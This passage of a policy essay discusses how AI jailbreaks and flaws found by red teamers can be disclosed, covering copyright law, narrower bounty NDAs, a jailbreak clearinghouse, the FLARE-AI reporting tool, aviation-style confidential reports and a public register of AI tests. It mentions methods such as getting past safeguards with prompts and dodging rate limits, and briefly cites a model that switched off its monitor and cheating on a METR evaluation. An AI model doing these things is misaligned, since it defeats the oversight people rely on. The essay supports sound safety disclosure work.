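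The refusal still helped researchers, because the Office took the view that several common methods do not break section 1201, including using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers sued under section 1201 can now cite this view. The article says the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked for this clarification, so it presents the outcome favorably, but it acknowledges that the other main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still poses a risk. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under that Act, but a test for racist output may not count as security research.

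The Librarian urged Congress to consider the wider issue. A new round of exemptions has begun, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new requests into ten classes but does not indicate whether AI research is among them. Any exemption would start in October 2027 and would not release anyone from an NDA, because it concerns copyright law, not contracts.

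### NDAs limited to harmful details

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting a bounty's NDA to full prompts and the harmful answers they produce. After a fix, or after a reasonable period without one, participants could describe their work in general terms. They could also notify governments and send the jailbreak to any other developer whose model it affects. Each developer could make these changes immediately by rewriting its own contract.

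Suppose a participant finds a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions from three companies' models. Under the narrower NDA, the participant could send the prompt to all three companies and to a government agency. Months later, the participant could publish a post saying that the safeguards had failed, which models were affected and how long each company took to fix the failure. The prompt and the instructions would stay secret.

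A developer might reasonably worry that a skilled reader may not need the full prompt if a blog post explains the idea behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not specify how general a description has to be or how long the waiting period should last. If the contract left both to the developer, the developer could refuse every draft or never declare the flaw fixed. A fixed limit, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues mention, would prevent an indefinite wait. To keep the developer from refusing every draft, the contract could list the facts that a participant may always publish.

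Developers also grade the reports, usually by criteria they do not publish. Someone can sign the NDA, submit a jailbreak, be told it is too minor for a reward, and still have to keep quiet about it. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained about this when OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to count the decision in published totals. This would make it harder to hide a serious flaw by giving it a low grade.

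These proposals are for bounties. Ana and the business customers would need similar terms in their own contracts, but companies have less reason to offer those terms when they are not trying to recruit security researchers who expect to publish.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to stand between finders and developers. The participant with the bomb-making prompt would then deal with one body instead of three companies:

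1. The clearinghouse checks who the participant is and has them sign a narrow NDA.
2. It grades the jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited embargo.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the participant publish and pays a reward from money the developers have contributed.

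It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would be useful but could easily mislead, because a popular model attracts more attackers and might have more reported jailbreaks than a weaker model that few people had tested. The clearinghouse would also need to publish a measure of effort, such as the hours people had spent testing each model.

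Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name an organisation to run the clearinghouse. Whoever runs it will hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want. CERT/CC has handled secret software flaws for decades, which is good evidence that a careful organisation can manage the risk. Funding by developers is also a problem, because those who pay for the rewards can threaten to leave when the clearinghouse grades them harshly, much as they can stop inviting an evaluator. A compulsory fee would remove that threat but would need a law.

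FLARE-AI, launched on 1 July 2026, is the beginning of such a system. The project's survey of 12 existing ways to report AI flaws found little consistency among them. Only 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations, according to *FLARE-AI*. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a careful researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations about a single flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms.

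The tool replaces these forms with one. It requires six answers and asks up to 30 relevant questions. It then suggests developers, government bodies and incident databases that should receive the report. The user chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it privately. If the user chooses CERT/CC, its staff review the report and, where it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

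At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. The team had consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but their participation does not commit those companies to act on reports. The tool also cannot override an NDA. It accepts anonymous reports, which may help someone under an NDA avoid discovery, but it gives them no defence if the developer identifies them.

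A bill from US Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer would have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of those flaws, according to an article on traeai, a technology news site. Avijit Ghosh, one of FLARE-AI's leaders, thinks the database would let people compare the safety of different systems.

### Aviation's confidential reports

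Aviation has a much older system that protects the person who reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn those at other airlines. (A red teamer who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is in much the same position.)

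The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still funds.

A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. NASA removes the name and other identifying details, and returns a stamped slip as proof that the pilot filed it. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the report in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

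- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported it within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection at all, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

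Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent NASA more than two million reports. NASA uses them to issue safety alerts and puts a selection in a public database. The protection has clearly persuaded people to report, though some probably file mainly to get the slip that proves they did.

NASA does not verify the reports, and because people choose whether to report, it warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. Once it has removed a reporter's identity, nobody can ask that person further questions. NASA also can't make anyone act on a warning. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

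In a 2023 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kris Shrishak argued that AI regulators should learn from aviation and collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied incident reporting in other fields, including transport, and proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

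Immunity would be the hardest part of the aviation system to copy. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it would be the one imposing the punishment. Ana has more to fear from the developer, which could sue her or end her access, and no agency can waive a private company's contract. An AI version would therefore need a law that overrides NDAs for reports to the chosen body, like the US rule that lets nurses report dangerous hospital software.

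Removing names would also protect AI testers less than it protects pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people in the US hold a pilot's licence, so a report of flying at the wrong altitude could have come from almost any of them. A description of how an unreleased model switched off its monitor might have only 30 possible authors. NASA's method would work better for faults in products with millions of users, but people who report those faults usually aren't bound by an NDA.

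### A public register of AI tests

All of these systems collect failures but would not count the tests in which nothing went wrong, so nobody could use them to calculate a failure rate. They would also miss any failure that its finder chose not to report. A register of tests would list each test before anyone knew the result, as registers of clinical trials do.

The problem a register would address has already occurred in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good models and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Readers who see only that score cannot correct for this. Singh et al. recommended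 that the site stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit private testing. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for a register of AI tests with deadlines and penalties. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in 2023, but it would list large models, not the tests run on them. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer. Before a company tests certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions ahead of their market release, it must register the trial in an EU database, with a summary of its plan. But only the authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, and the company does not have to post results.

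A register modelled on the US law for drug trials might have these terms:

| | Drug trials in the US | Possible register of AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| What to list | The trial and its planned measures | The model version, the evaluator, the access given, the main measure, and any right to approve publication |
| When to register | Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient | Before testing starts |
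| Who registers | One responsible party, usually the sponsor | The developer |
| Which studies | Most trials of regulated products after phase 1 | Tests by outsiders who get access that the public lacks |
| Results due | Usually within a year | Within 90 days of the end of testing, with a limited extension for unfixed flaws |
| Penalty | A fine, which can grow daily | A daily fine and a public list of overdue results |

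The developer should register the tests because only it knows about all of them, but the evaluator could check its own entry for mistakes. A public body such as NIST could run the register. To protect plans for unreleased products, that body could date each entry and keep the entry sealed until the model's release or for one year, whichever comes first. The US already lets makers of unapproved medical devices delay publication of their trial registrations in a similar way.

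The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial and for years afterwards, while a developer may produce several versions of a model in a month. By the time a result became public, the version tested might no longer exist. This is a good reason to set a short deadline and to name the exact version, so that readers don't apply the result to a different one. Old results would still show whether a developer tends to find and fix problems before release.

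AI tests are also far cheaper than clinical trials. A developer's staff can run thousands in a day, and a register that listed them all would be too long to be useful. The table therefore leaves out internal tests, but this would let a developer avoid registration by doing more of its testing in-house. A rule could narrow this loophole by requiring developers to register any test, internal or external, that they intend to cite as evidence that a model is safe. They would have to declare that intention before seeing the result.

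Some tests have no outcome that anyone can define in advance. Researchers running a heart trial can decide beforehand to count deaths, but a red teamer may find a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. For open-ended tests like red teaming, the register could record the hours spent, the access given and the general subject. For measured tests, stating the method in advance could make a great difference. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, so a developer that could choose the counting rule after the test could get almost any result it wanted.

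The register would not help much with business customers. A company that buys an AI system and tries it for three months does not get special access, and asking every such company to register would be a heavy burden. The hypothetical pilots that failed without anyone hearing of them would still go unrecorded.

### What protected disclosure could cost

Developers might invite fewer outsiders if they could no longer control what those people say. OpenAI withdrew access from Labenz and the Sora artists after they broke its expectations, but that does not show whether it would have invited them under looser terms. Some evidence suggests that looser terms would not deter developers. Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme to anyone without requiring an NDA, and four large developers accepted an assessment by METR that they could not veto. However, these companies all volunteered, and they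 may have had the least to hide or the most to gain. If a law imposed the same terms on every developer, none could gain an advantage by insisting on secrecy, but some might stop using outside testers unless the law also required outside tests.

People inside a company may also speak less freely to an evaluator who can publish. This is plausible, and aviation offers indirect support, since pilots were wary of reporting to the FAA, but nobody seems to have measured the effect at an AI company. The clearest example of weakened candour involves investigators rather than company staff. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack softened their own drafting partly because METR needs good relations with developers. A right to publish would not remove that pressure, but it would take away one of the developer's means of applying it.

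Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps some developers from answering reports, and there is better evidence for this fear. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but retreated after a public backlash. This shows that at least one developer cares a great deal about liability, but it does not prove that any developer has ignored a report because of it.

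A law could reduce developers' fear of reports by barring their use in court, much as the FAA's rule bars the use of safety reports in enforcement. But someone injured by a known fault may need the report to prove that the developer knew. Lawmakers could protect the report itself and still let injured people obtain the developer's own logs and emails. That might be enough to make developers accept reports, although it would do little to reassure a company worried about what its emails contain.

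Firm evidence shows that open reporting attracts many poor reports. The security company Sophos has run a public bounty for software flaws since December 2017. Its *Bug Bounties in the Mythos Era* reports 7,091 submissions, of which Sophos paid for 1,343. Staff handled more than five submissions for each one that earned a reward. Some unpaid submissions may have described genuine flaws that someone else had already reported. Google's decision in October 2026 to pause part of its open-source bounty suggests that automated submissions are making the problem worse.

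A developer can often check a jailbreak report by running the prompt 20 times and counting how often it works. A clearinghouse could automate this and send a person only the reports whose prompts work. Reports like Ana's would be harder to sort. A model that switched off its monitor once during a long programming task might not do so again in 20 attempts, so an automatic filter could easily reject a report that a careful reader would keep.
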